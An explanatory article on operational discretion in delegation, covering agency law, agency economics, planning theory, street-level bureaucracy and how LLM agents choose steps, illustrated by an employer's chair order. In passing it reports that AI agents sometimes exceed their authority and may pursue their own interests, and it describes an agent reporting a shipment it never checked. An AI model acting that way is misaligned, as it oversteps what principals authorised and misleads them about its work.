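# Operational Discretion: Why a Principal Cannot Control Every Action of a Delegated Agent

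## What is operational discretion?

Operational discretion is an agent's freedom to choose how, and sometimes when, to do a task for a principal. The principal assigns the task and sets its aim and limits, and the agent carries it out. The agent may be a person, an organization or a software system. Examples of principal and agent are a client and a lawyer, shareholders and a chief executive, and a traveller and a program that books flights. Lawyers and economists have long studied this relationship, and computer scientists began studying it when they started building software that acts on a user's behalf.

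Suppose an employer tells a buyer to get 200 chairs by Friday for at most 20,000. The order is fairly clear, and an accountant could check afterwards whether the buyer followed it, but it leaves most of the purchase undecided.

| Matter | Terms of the order | Choices left to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Chairs | Model, material, colour, new or used |
| Quantity | 200 | One purchase or several |
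| Time | By Friday | How long to search before ordering |
| Money | At most 20,000 | How much to spend, and whether on better chairs or faster delivery |
| Supplier | None | Whom to ask, whom to trust, whether to haggle |

Some gaps are in the wording. "By Friday" might mean that the chairs must arrive by then, or only that the buyer must have ordered them. The 20,000 may or may not include delivery, and "get" could mean rent as well as buy. Other gaps appear during the work, as when the buyer learns on Wednesday that the cheapest supplier has only 180 chairs in stock.

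### Delegation and the scope of authority

To delegate a task is to hand it over along with some power to decide. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), a founding work of the economics of agency, defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service that "involves delegating some decision making authority to the agent". Under this definition, there is no agency relationship if the person performing the service has nothing to decide.

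American law starts with control. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of the common law, agency arises when two parties agree that one will act for the other, "subject to the principal's control". The two definitions are compatible if control doesn't require commanding every movement. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's comment that control will be incomplete because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". The employer keeps the formal right to decide about the chairs, but the buyer has much of the real control over which ones arrive.

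The same holds when the agent is software. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how AI agents disappoint their users, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task. Because people give these agents vague instructions in ordinary language, they also hand over considerable authority to decide how to do the task.

That authority has limits, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes clear boundaries in its definition of delegation, along with the transfer of responsibility and accountability. The scope of authority is the set of actions the principal has authorized, which may be smaller than the set the agent is able to take. For example, a buyer authorized to spend 20,000 on chairs may have a company card with a limit of 50,000.

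*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) writes this set down formally for AI agents and calls it a delegation envelope. Out of all the actions *A* open to the agent, the envelope is

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)},

which means the actions that pass four tests at once. Roughly, and with the chairs in mind, the tests ask whether the action fits the meaning of the request (σ), whether the agent has enough evidence for it (ε), whether it follows the required procedure (π) and whether the organization's rules allow it (ι). Inside the envelope the agent may act alone. At its boundary the agent must ask, and outside it the agent must refer the matter upward or do nothing.

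The agent can often only estimate whether an action passes the four tests. A second version of the envelope therefore includes an action when the probability that it passes all four reaches a threshold, which never falls as the stakes rise. A buyer who is 80 percent sure that the employer would accept folding chairs might reasonably place a refundable order, but ask before placing a nonrefundable one.

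In law, the scope of an agent's authority also depends partly on how the agent interprets the situation. According to the American Law Institute, an agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said and done that the principal wants the action taken. The buyer therefore has to judge the limits of that authority as well as the chairs.

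### Open and closed delegation

Research on software agents offers a precise account of how much a principal leaves open. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) defines a task as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world it should bring about. It writes Delegates(A B τ) for "A delegates τ to B". Whoever delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and whoever delegates a result also delegates at least one action that would produce it, even without knowing which. An employer who asks for 200 chairs in a hall therefore also delegates the phone calls, comparisons between suppliers and payment needed to get them there, and may never learn what those actions were.

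Delegation ranges from closed to open. In the most closed form, the principal specifies the task completely and expects the agent only to carry it out, as in "call this supplier, order 200 of this model at 95 each, and pay by transfer." In the most open form, the principal gives only an abstract action or a result. Most orders, including the chair order, fall somewhere in between.

An open task usually leaves the steps to the agent, who has to find or build a plan. A task can also leave open whether and when to act. The order "If the price drops below 90, buy" states its condition in full. With "Buy if the moment is right", the agent must work out what would make the moment right as well as watch for it. Falcone and Castelfranchi concede in a footnote that even the first order leaves a little to the agent, who has to test the condition and may need to plan how to do so. For example, the agent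 may have to decide whether a price of 88 before delivery charges counts as below 90.

An agent has discretion about a task when the principal has delegated some decision about that task to it. Open delegation, in which the principal gives the agent a goal but no plan, always creates discretion because the agent has to find a plan, apply it and sometimes choose between alternatives.

Either party can later adjust the arrangement, including its degree of openness. The employer can ring on Tuesday and insist on wood, or the buyer can ring and ask whether wood matters, giving back a decision that the order had left open. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, count openness as one of four things that determine an agent's autonomy, along with the agent's freedom to reopen the negotiation, the degree and kind of control, and the strength of the delegation.

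### Does adjusting one's own movements count?

Falcone and Castelfranchi also make the more radical claim that delegating an action to an autonomous agent always leaves something open, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions while performing them. For example, a buyer following a complete script over the phone still has to speak louder on a bad line and redial when the call drops. The claim is surely true, but it is less obvious that a principal should care about such adjustments.

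American courts have had to settle a similar question, because federal law shields the government from negligence suits over its employees' discretionary functions. *United States v. Gaubert* (1991) arose after federal regulators became closely involved in running a Texas savings and loan association. They recommended a consultant, mediated salary disputes and advised on when to put subsidiaries into bankruptcy. The association's former chairman sued, and an appeals court held that the law protected policy decisions but not such "operational actions". The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that a discretionary act must involve judgment or choice, which day-to-day management regularly requires. An employee has no room for choice only when a mandatory rule prescribes the conduct.

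The exception's second condition is that the choice must be based on considerations of public policy. The Court gave the example of an official driving a car. Driving "requires the constant exercise of discretion", according to the passage quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *O'Toole v. U.S.* (2002), but that discretion is hardly grounded in regulatory policy, so the exception does not protect the government when an official drives negligently.

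The policy condition exists to decide who can sue the government, so a private employer has no reason to adopt it. Discretion matters to a principal when several actions are permissible and the principal, knowing the circumstances, would prefer one of them. This excludes choices to which the principal is indifferent, such as which hand the buyer holds the telephone in. It also excludes cases where only one response is acceptable, such as keeping a van on the road, because the principal is then relying more on the agent's skill than on the agent's judgment. An adjustment is not excluded just because it is small, since a driver's small steering corrections matter a great deal to the principal if they end in a collision.

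By that standard, most self-adjustment involves openness but little discretion, though the line between them is not sharp. If the scripted supplier's telephone is busy all Wednesday, redialling starts as a mechanical correction, but by the evening continuing to redial is a decision to risk the deadline. The Restatement supports this reading in a comment, quoted by Kolt, that an agent must still decide what to do at the time of acting even when the principal's language is detailed and leaves no real doubt about its meaning.

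### Own ends, disobedience and error

Discretion over means is different from an agent's freedom to choose its own ends, though the two are easy to confuse. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish executive autonomy, where the agent decides only how to execute a given plan, from planning autonomy, where the agent chooses the plan, and from goal autonomy, where the agent may have or find goals. Operational discretion is mainly a matter of planning autonomy. A single act can still involve a choice of both means and ends. For example, a buyer might keep to the quantity, date and price in an order but pick a cousin's firm as the supplier in order to enrich the cousin. The duty of loyalty in agency law forbids an agent from exploiting such gaps in the instructions for private benefit without the principal's consent.

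A buyer who exceeds the budget by spending 23,000 is disobeying rather than using discretion, because the purchase falls outside the scope of the buyer's authority. AI agents sometimes exceed their authority too. But the literal instructions do not always mark the limits of that authority. The buyer might get 220 chairs within the budget so that there are spares, or buy benches that seat 200 because no supplier can deliver chairs in time. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the first overhelp and the second critical help, which achieves the relevant result by changing the plan. They expect little trouble from either in the normal case, since principals usually entitle their agents, openly or tacitly, to take such initiative. Problems arise when the change upsets another part of the principal's plan, or when the agent's role does not permit it. Kolt describes a similar legal duty for human agents,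 who must reasonably infer what the principal wants. This can sometimes mean departing from explicit instructions, and in some circumstances it means asking first.

A bad result can come from a slip, poor use of discretion, or bad luck. A buyer who types 20 instead of 200 makes a slip that involves no decision. A buyer who picks the first supplier on the list without checking its record uses discretion badly. A third buyer checks carefully and picks a reliable firm, but its lorry breaks down. In all three cases the hall is not ready on Friday, and the employer cannot tell why from that alone.

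### What the principal cannot see

Economists have two names for this difficulty, both set out in *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984). One is hidden action, in which the principal cannot directly observe what the agent does and the outcome depends only partly on the agent's action. If it depended on the action alone, the principal could infer the action from the outcome. The typical hidden action is effort. If the chairs cost 19,500, the principal cannot tell whether the buyer called one supplier or called fifteen in a week when chairs were scarce.

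In the case of hidden information, the agent acts on something the principal has not observed. The principal may see the action but be unable to tell whether it was right. For example, a buyer pays a second supplier 1,500 more after hearing that the first delivers late. The employer has the invoice but did not hear the warning. Arrow remarks in passing that the agent should use such information, a point that is easy to miss because the literature focuses so heavily on abuse. Forbidding the buyer to act on the warning would protect the employer from a dishonest buyer, but the employer would also lose the benefit of an honest buyer's knowledge.

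Jensen and Meckling supply the accounting. If both parties pursue their own interests, they argue, the agent will probably depart at times from what is best for the principal, and neither party can generally prevent this without some expense. Agency costs are the sum of three items:

agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss.

Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to limit the agent's departures from the principal's interests. This definition counts budget restrictions and operating rules as monitoring, so it would include the ceiling of 20,000. In a narrower sense, monitoring means observing actions or results in order to correct, stop, reward or punish. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct or to promise compensation for bad conduct. Residual loss is the money value of the gap between the agent's decisions and those that would have been best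 for the principal.

Suppose the employer pays an assistant 150 to check prices, and the buyer spends time worth 50 collecting written quotations to prove fair dealing. The purchase is still worth 400 less to the employer than the best one available. These three amounts add up to agency costs of 600. The employer should not try to eliminate the 400 regardless of cost, because a further check that costs 100 and recovers 60 leaves the employer worse off. Jensen and Meckling find such costs in any cooperative effort, not only in formal agency, and give the writing of their own paper as an example.

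### Agents with no interests of their own

Much of this theory assumes an agent who would like to work less or earn more, but an agent without self-interest would still have discretion. A program given the chair order would have no cousin to favor, no commission to earn and no wish to finish early. It would still have to choose between plastic chairs at 85 and padded ones at 98, because the order allows both and the employer has never said how much comfort is worth.

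Kolt gives the example of an AI agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Because the user has not said which platform to use, what to sell, to whom, or how, the agent must exercise discretion "like traditional human agents". Legal scholars once compared such programs to typewriters and calculators, but Kolt considers that comparison outdated. Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that current AI agents pursue interests of their own, but they can fail their users even without such interests. Residual loss, which measures the gap between the agent's decision and the one that would be best for the principal, can also arise without selfishness, because the agent may not know what the principal prefers.

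Falcone and Castelfranchi leave the agent's own goals out of their analysis, but it still centres on discretion and a trade-off: the better an agent is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the more likely it is to produce a result that differs from what the principal expected.

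## How does an agent choose its steps while carrying out a task?

An agent carrying out an open task usually works in a cycle. It observes the situation, compares it with the goal, picks a plan or repairs the current one, acts, checks the result, and starts again. For example, a buyer who needs 200 chairs finds a supplier with enough in stock and orders them. The supplier later writes that only 180 are left. The buyer compares this with the order, sees that 20 chairs are missing, and orders those elsewhere. The buyer keeps most of the original plan but now has two deliveries to check.

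Falcone and Castelfranchi treat checking as a separate action that verifies that another action's relevant results hold. A confirmation email shows that the supplier has received the order for chairs, but someone has to count the chairs in the hall to know that the order has succeeded.

In lecture notes on practical reasoning, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) divide the thinking in this cycle into deliberation, which is deciding what state of affairs to bring about, and means-ends reasoning, which is deciding how to bring it about. A principal who delegates a task has already done most of the deliberation, but some remains for the agent because each means becomes a small end of its own. For example, once the buyer has decided to collect quotations, they must also decide how many are enough.

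### Fixed sequences and conditional plans

A fixed sequence is a list of actions that the agent performs in order, whatever happens on the way. A conditional plan is a rule that gives an action for each thing the agent might observe. Formally, it is a function π from the observations so far to the next action:

aₜ₊₁ = π(o₁, …, oₜ).

A fixed sequence is a conditional plan in which π ignores the observations and depends only on how many steps the agent has taken. The best conditional plan therefore does at least as well on average as the best fixed sequence, as long as observing and thinking take no time or other resources.

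Suppose the buyer has found two suppliers. Supplier A charges 14,000 and has a 70 percent chance of delivering on time. Supplier B charges 18,000 and is certain to deliver on time. The employer will need the chairs for years, so it would still have to pay for a late delivery. If there are no chairs on Friday, the employer must also postpone the opening of the hall, which costs a further 10,000. The buyer can phone A first, for free, and find out for certain whether A can deliver on time.

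| Plan | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Order from A without phoning | 14,000 + 0.3 × 10,000 | 17,000 |
| Order from B | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Phone A, then order from A if it can deliver and from B if it cannot | 0.7 × 14,000 + 0.3 × 18,000 | 15,200 |

Phoning first saves 1,800 on average compared with ordering from A without checking. The saving comes entirely from the 30 percent of cases in which A cannot deliver, where the buyer pays B 18,000 instead of losing 24,000 on late chairs and a postponed opening.

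The best plan is complete but leaves the choice of supplier open until the call. If the employer asks on Monday morning which supplier will get the order, the buyer can only answer that it depends on what A says.

The same comparison works for any set of actions and circumstances. If c(a, s) is the cost of action a in circumstances s, and p(s) is the probability of those circumstances, then

minₐ Σₛ p(s) c(a, s) ≥ Σₛ p(s) minₐ c(a, s).

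An agent can pick one action for all circumstances, or learn the circumstances first and then pick. The difference in expected value between these two approaches is the most the agent should give up to learn the circumstances.

The call's value depends on how uncertain the buyer is. If A has a 95 percent chance of delivering on time, the call saves only 300. It saves the most, 2,400, when that chance is 60 percent, because ordering from A without calling then costs the same on average as ordering from B. If A's sales clerk would say yes regardless of the truth, the call is worth nothing, because the answer could not change the order.

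A plan can include conditional branches for uncertain facts, but real tasks contain so many that the branches soon become too numerous to write out. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) describes how this troubled early planning programs in artificial intelligence. A program could include a branch for a specific, detectable uncertainty it had anticipated. Otherwise the agent needed a new plan. The paper divides the reasons for revising a plan into contingencies and opportunities. In its example, a person is walking to the kitchen for a pen. A shut kitchen door is a contingency, and another pen on a desk along the way is an opportunity. Opportunities are harder to test for because they are less obtrusive. The walker has to stop at the shut door but can pass the desk without noticing the pen.

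### Plans with parts left open

An agent can begin with much of its plan undecided. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which the agent fills in later. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this philosophical theory into a design for artificial agents.

Their design starts from the limits of real agents. Thinking takes time, and the longer an agent thinks, the more likely the world is to change and undermine its assumptions. Agents also cannot foresee everything, so the details of a distant step are often not worth working out. In one of their examples, a person decides to pick up a book at a shop but leaves for later which route to take and which credit card to use.

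Even an unfinished plan gives the agent a definite problem to work on, such as how to get the book, and rules out some options. Someone who plans to attend a meeting does not need to weigh activities that would make her miss it. For this to work, her plans must be consistent with each other and with her beliefs. She must also fill them in by the time she needs the details, a requirement that Bratman and colleagues call means-end coherence. Finally, her plans must be fairly stable, because they save her no thinking if she keeps reconsidering them.

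In the design, a filter discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans before the agent spends time weighing them. An override mechanism lets some of these options through anyway, for instance when they promise a large saving. The agent is "cautious" when a conflicting option triggers the override and "bold" when it does not. For example, a buyer who has settled on supplier B and then sees an advertisement for cheaper chairs is cautious if they stop to consider the cheaper chairs and bold if they don't.

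Neither is always right. Bratman and colleagues imagine a robot, Rosie, that sets out to repair a computer display by replacing its picture tube and takes a new tube along.

| What the robot finds | Does it reconsider the plan? | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast control is off | Yes, and it turns up the contrast | Yes, this is much cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes, and it repairs the tube | No, the gain is smaller than the cost of thinking |
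| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes, and it replaces the tube as planned | No, the thinking changed nothing |
| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | No | No |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing the two would crowd out important work | No | Yes |

In the last case the robot installs the worse tube and is right not to have thought about it. No design can avoid all the bad cases, because the robot would have to know the result of deliberating before it deliberated. Making the robot less likely to waste thought also makes it more likely to miss something worthwhile. A designer can at best fit the override to the work. If tubes are expensive, the robot should reconsider whenever an alternative to replacement comes up. If two kinds of tube hardly differ, it should use the one it brought.

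Phoning A was the best plan in the supplier calculation because the call was free and the calculation left out the time the buyer would spend comparing options. With thirty suppliers to compare, a buyer might do better to choose a decent one quickly.

### Plans as resources

*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) makes a more radical criticism of the idea that people act by carrying out plans. It begins with a contrast between two navigators, drawn from earlier anthropologists. The European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before responding. The navigator from Truk, a group of Pacific islands, begins with a destination and steers by the wind, waves, stars and the sound of water on the boat. He can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe his course.

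Suchman argues that all action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, "however planned or unplanned". People use plans to think about an action beforehand and account for it afterwards, but a plan does not determine what they do while acting. Suchman compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can omit most of the terrain because the traveller will be there to look at it. The traveller must match the map to the ground, and the map alone does not show how. Suchman holds that a theory of action has to explain this matching, and that saying people follow plans only restates the problem.

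The main evidence comes from video recordings of people using a photocopier. Xerox had advertised the large new model by saying that users only had to press a green button, but customers complained that it was too complicated. Suchman recorded colleagues at the research centre trying the machine, and even scientists and engineers had trouble. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, a later edition of the work, Suchman attributes their difficulties to unfamiliarity with this particular machine and argues that better instructions would never remove the need to interpret them. The recordings are good evidence about instructions but weaker evidence about action in general, because people using an unfamiliar machine have more to interpret than people doing their usual work.

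Agre and Chapman built a program, Pengi, that shows how much an agent can do without a plan. Pengi plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. Sometimes no cube is in line with a bee, and the penguin must kick one cube against another so that it stops in the right place, then kick it again. A conventional planner might write this out as four steps and keep checking that they still applied. Pengi in effect works out afresh at each moment what to do, though its reasoning can include ideas about what may happen next. This works well when most of the relevant facts are on the screen, but a buyer has to remember what a supplier promised days earlier.

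Bratman and Suchman agree that plans are incomplete and that agents must adapt them to circumstances, but they differ over how a plan affects later choices. Bratman argues that adopting a plan commits the agent, which helps explain what the agent does next and which options the agent ignores. Suchman treats the plan as one of several things the agent can consult, alongside the situation itself. Bratman also expects agents to fill the gaps in a plan with more detailed plans, while Suchman points to improvised responses and practical skills that people can describe only roughly.

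Suppose the buyer plans to order from supplier A if A can deliver by Friday. The buyer phones, and the clerk says, "That should be fine." Bratman's theory explains why the buyer has stopped browsing catalogues and is talking to A. Suchman's theory explains why the plan cannot determine whether "should be fine" means yes, so the buyer has to judge from the clerk's tone or ask another question.

Suchman's position seems too strong if it implies that plans have little influence on action, since a plan that keeps the buyer from phoning a tenth supplier affects the purchase. Bratman and colleagues ask only for as much detail as the agent believes necessary for success, so they avoid the excessive requirement of a further plan for every gap. For example, a buyer who can already recognize a hesitant yes does not need a plan for doing so.

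### When to act, ask, stop or pass work on

Besides choosing a supplier, the buyer has to decide how to use the time until Friday. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe choosing when to act as a form of initiative that the agent takes in response to its environment, and that the principal may not know about. Suppose B must receive the order by noon on Wednesday, and nobody at A has answered the phone by then. At a 70 percent chance of timely delivery, ordering from A is still 1,000 cheaper on average. But the unanswered calls may lower the buyer's estimate of that chance, and if it falls below 60 percent, B becomes the better choice.

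Asking the principal works like the call to A. Suppose plastic chairs would save 1,000, and the buyer is 80 percent sure that the employer would accept them. If the employer refuses them, the mistake costs 3,000. Ordering plastic without asking gains 200 on average (0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 3,000). Asking first gains 800 on average, because the buyer orders plastic only if the employer agrees, so asking is worth up to 600. If the buyer were 99 percent sure, asking would be worth only 30, which is probably less than the cost of interrupting the employer. This arithmetic applies only within the buyer's authority. At the edge of it, the buyer should ask even if the expected saving is small.

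The buyer should stop looking when the next piece of information would cost more than it is expected to save. Another quotation is not worth getting if it takes time worth 50 and has a one in ten chance of saving 300. Sometimes the buyer should stop the whole task. If no supplier can deliver by Friday, the employer may prefer to rent benches or move the opening, and the buyer cannot make that choice just by comparing prices.

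The buyer can also delegate part of the work, for example by hiring a carrier to collect the chairs, and then becomes a principal too. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that people can cooperate in this way on a plan that nobody knows in full. The employer knows what the chairs are for, the buyer knows why A lost the order, and the carrier knows which roads the lorry will take.

These calculations also take time, and an agent that first calculated whether each one was worth making would never finish. Bratman and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand how readily the agent should reconsider, then adjusting this with experience. The agent should reconsider less readily if it notices much fruitless deliberation, and more readily if it notices many missed opportunities. People with too many cases to think about often settle such questions by routine.

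### Routines under heavy caseloads

The political scientist Michael Lipsky studied this question in public services. *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969) defines street-level bureaucrats as public employees who deal constantly with citizens, have considerable independence in their work and can greatly affect people's lives. It focuses on police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) applies the theory more widely, including to social workers. Street-level bureaucrats are trained to respond to each person's needs, but large classes and huge caseloads force them to deal with people "on a mass basis".

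A routine is a conditional plan that uses only a few of the available observations. A police officer breaking up a fight in a bar may arrest both people because there is no time to find out who started it. Lower court judges in big cities, who process tens of thousands of cases a year, decide on bail and sentences without knowing the defendant's background. When something goes wrong in a classroom, a teacher may look first at the pupils with a record of making trouble. In each case, the agent saves time by not learning something that could have changed the decision.

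Agents also have to ration their time between cases. Police officers cannot enforce every law all the time, so they choose which to enforce. Some teachers who feel unable to teach the whole class concentrate on the children they consider bright. A judge may give a few cases a full hearing while many other people wait. Lipsky does not blame this judge, because judges are supposed to give everyone a full hearing.

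Agencies can also reduce their workload by making their services unpleasant or difficult to use. Lipsky's examples include New York's procedures for complaining about housing violations, which were almost impossible to understand, and cursory burglary investigations, after which citizens reported fewer burglaries. Only some welfare workers openly discourage people from applying, but the way agencies administer welfare reduces the number who seek it. Lipsky therefore looks for the explanation in what workers do every day.

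Danger, like lack of time, leads to routines. Lipsky suggests that police officers will use safety routines more often than the danger seems to warrant. An officer cannot know which encounter will turn violent, and a single mistake may be fatal. Traffic enforcement is different because stopping an occasional driver is enough to deter others. As in the supplier calculation, the greater the loss from a failure, the lower the probability of failure at which a precaution becomes worthwhile.

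Routines can also move decisions from one person to another. Lipsky found that juvenile court judges kept the formal authority to decide but relied so heavily on reports from police and probation officers that they had effectively handed the decision to them.

Lipsky argues that the decisions and routines of street-level workers "effectively become the public policies they carry out", so it matters which observations a routine uses. In his account, workers' simplifications absorb racial and class stereotypes, and the results can then appear to confirm those stereotypes. Police officers who patrol one group more heavily will have more confrontations with that group, and may take these as proof that they were right to suspect it. Checking the results does not correct the routine, because the routine helped produce them.

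Lipsky's 1969 paper brings together other people's studies and offers several of its claims, including the one about safety routines, as hypotheses. It explains convincingly why overworked agents simplify, but does not measure how many decisions they would have made differently with more time.

### The cycle in an AI agent

Many current AI agents choose their steps by repeatedly running a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot contact a supplier by itself. A surrounding program, often called a harness or scaffold, gives the model the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools, such as web search, email and payment. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which names a tool and supplies details such as the words to search for. The surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to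 the text and runs the model again. This cycle continues until the model produces a final answer or the agent reaches a limit on time, money or steps.

Given the chair order, the model might first call the search tool. The results list suppliers A and B, and the next call sends A an email asking about Friday. If A replies that it has only 180 chairs, the model might search for another 20 or ask the user whether 180 would do. No programmer had to write a branch for 180 chairs. The agent still has a rule for choosing actions from observations, as in a conditional plan, but the rule is implicit in the numbers that training set inside the model. The rule usually includes some randomness, so two runs with the same order can take different paths.

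Some agents also write a list of steps at the start. The surrounding program keeps this list in the text the model reads before each call, along with the latest results. The basic loop doesn't force the next call to match the list, so a written plan works much as Suchman describes, as one resource among others. A developer who wants the firmer commitment in Bratman's theory can try to train the model to keep to its plans, or add software that blocks calls that conflict with them.

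Asking, stopping and passing work on are also decisions the model makes by producing text. It asks by writing to the user, stops by giving a final answer, and passes work on by calling a tool that starts another agent with its own instructions. The model does nothing between runs, so to wait for a condition, as in the order "If the price drops below 90, buy", it needs the surrounding program to start it again at set times or when a new price arrives. Developers can also take some decisions away from the model, for example by having the program request the user's approval before every payment.

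During the task, the model learns only from the text it receives. If the payment tool returns "order accepted" and the model reports that the chairs are on their way, it has reported a shipment without checking that it happened. On a long task, the text may also grow beyond what the model can process, and the surrounding program then has to cut or summarize earlier results. If the summary omits A's warning that its lorries do not run on Thursdays, the agent will choose its next step without that information.

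## Why can instructions not settle every action in advance?

Four separate obstacles make it difficult for a principal to remove all of an agent's discretion by writing a complete conditional plan, with an instruction for everything the agent might encounter. There may be too many situations to list, the principal may lack facts that the agent will have, nobody anticipates some events, and general words leave some cases unclear.

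### The number of situations

Suppose a task has ten steps, and each step ends in one of four findings. For a buyer ringing suppliers, these might be that the supplier accepts, refuses, asks for more money or doesn't answer. A complete plan needs one instruction for the first step, four for the second, sixteen for the third, and so on up to 4⁹ = 262,144 for the tenth:

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁹ = 349,525.

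An employer who spent a minute on each instruction would need almost three years of eight-hour working days. An eleventh step would raise the total to 1,398,101 instructions. The buyer will use only ten of the 349,525 instructions, one for each step, and could instead make those ten decisions as each situation arises.

Kaelbling and colleagues (1998), who study planning for machines that cannot fully observe their surroundings, call this structure a policy tree. Each node holds an action, and each branch from it stands for an observation. The tree is "a complete recipe for t steps of conditional behavior". Finding the best tree is harder than writing one down. Even with two possible actions at each node, there are 2 to the power of 349,525 different trees, a number with more than 105,000 digits. Planning programs can discard many of these because some trees never do better than others in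 any circumstances.

The plan needs 349,525 instructions only if the right action at each step depends on the whole history of findings. If it depends only on the step and the latest finding, the plan needs just 1 + 9 × 4 = 37. Most real tasks include both kinds of decision. "If a supplier refuses, ring the next one on the list" works at any point in the week, but whether to pay 500 more for fast delivery on Wednesday may depend on every quotation since Monday.

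The artificial intelligence researcher Marcel Schoppers proposed giving machines "universal plans", which prescribe an action for every situation the machine could meet. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that a machine with *n* independent yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations, and that a circuit storing a plan for all of them will generally need on the order of 2ⁿ components. Thirty sensors give more than a billion situations. Ginsberg's example of a hard case was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 362,880 possible arrangements.

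Chapman, one of the designers of the penguin program Pengi, replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with a similar program, Blockhead, that solves the fruitcake problem efficiently. Both seem to be right, because Ginsberg counted plans in general, most of which have no pattern, whereas the tasks people care about usually have patterns that a short program can exploit. Ginsberg also did not dispute that an agent can plan for all the reasonably likely contingencies. His count rules out an exhaustive list for most long tasks, but a compact rule might still cover the same cases.

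### Knowledge the principal lacks

A compact rule has to mention the right facts, and the principal may not know what they are. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, described a kind of knowledge outside the sciences, "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". It includes knowing that a machine stands idle part of the day, that surplus stock could cover an interruption in supplies, or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty.

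Hayek was arguing against central planning of whole economies. Planners work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details that may matter to a particular decision. Figures might show 4,000 chairs in a city's warehouses without showing that 200 of them are two streets from the hall and that their owner wants the space cleared by Thursday. Planners must therefore find a way to leave decisions that depend on such facts to the "man on the spot". According to Hayek, goods keep flowing only through constant small adjustments, "by B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver", much as the buyer makes adjustments during the week.

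A principal can give instructions that depend on a fact they don't know. The employer doesn't know whether supplier A has stock but can still write "order from A if it has stock, and otherwise from B". The problem arises when the principal doesn't know which facts to ask about. An employer who has never heard of the warehouse can't write a clause about its owner's deadline. "Take any bargain you come across" would cover the warehouse, but the buyer would have to decide what counts as a bargain.

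The buyer could also report the discovery and let the employer decide. Hayek allows for this, since he says people's special knowledge is useful if others either leave the decision to them or make it with their active cooperation. So the argument shows only that the agent must take part in the decision, not that the agent must make it. Reporting works well for a few large decisions with time to spare, but badly when the opportunity is brief or when the agent notices forty details and can't tell which would interest the principal.

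Information also has to reach the person on the spot, who sees only the immediate surroundings. Hayek argues that this person needs to know surprisingly little about the rest of the world. When tin becomes scarce, its users can respond to the higher price without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. No market price shows the buyer what a late delivery would cost this particular employer, so the employer has to supply the figure. A buyer who knows that a postponed opening costs 10,000 hardly needs to know the reasons.

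### Events nobody foresaw

Sometimes instructions omit a circumstance because neither party thought of it. Ginsberg imagines someone trying to stack two blocks in a room with a baby who keeps moving the first block while they fetch the second. After this happens a couple of times, the person may carry both blocks at once, put the second one down first and hope, or lock the baby in the bathroom. It also matters whose baby it is, since people can discipline their own more effectively. Anyone can make these choices when they come up, but very few people would have included them in a plan for stacking blocks.

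In 1986, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart based a theory of contracts on gaps of this kind. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) summarizes the idea: because parties cannot fully specify contingencies beforehand, what happens depends on later adaptation and on who holds the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart connect these rights with ownership, since the owner of a machine may decide on any use of it that the contract does not mention. In the chair order, the employer holds these rights.

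A contract can also be incomplete about things that everyone foresees. *Unit 6 The firm*, a chapter from an economics textbook, gives the example of effort, which employers care about but may be unable to observe or prove to a court. Park adds prudence, fairness and safety margins, which are also hard to measure and so hard to put in a contract. Better measurement might close such gaps, but it doesn't help with events that nobody has thought of.

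Principals can partly guard against unforeseen events by writing instructions that say how to respond to an effect, whatever its cause. The employer can write "if for any reason the chairs will be late, rent benches" without foreseeing a flood, a strike or a bankrupt supplier. This instruction fails if benches are the wrong response to the cause of the delay, as they would be if the hall had flooded. A broader instruction, "if anything unexpected happens, ring me", covers every surprise, but it works only if the buyer recognizes that something unexpected has happened and the employer answers the telephone.

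### Words with unclear cases

Even a principal who foresaw every situation would still have to describe it, and it can be unclear what general words cover. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words their open texture.

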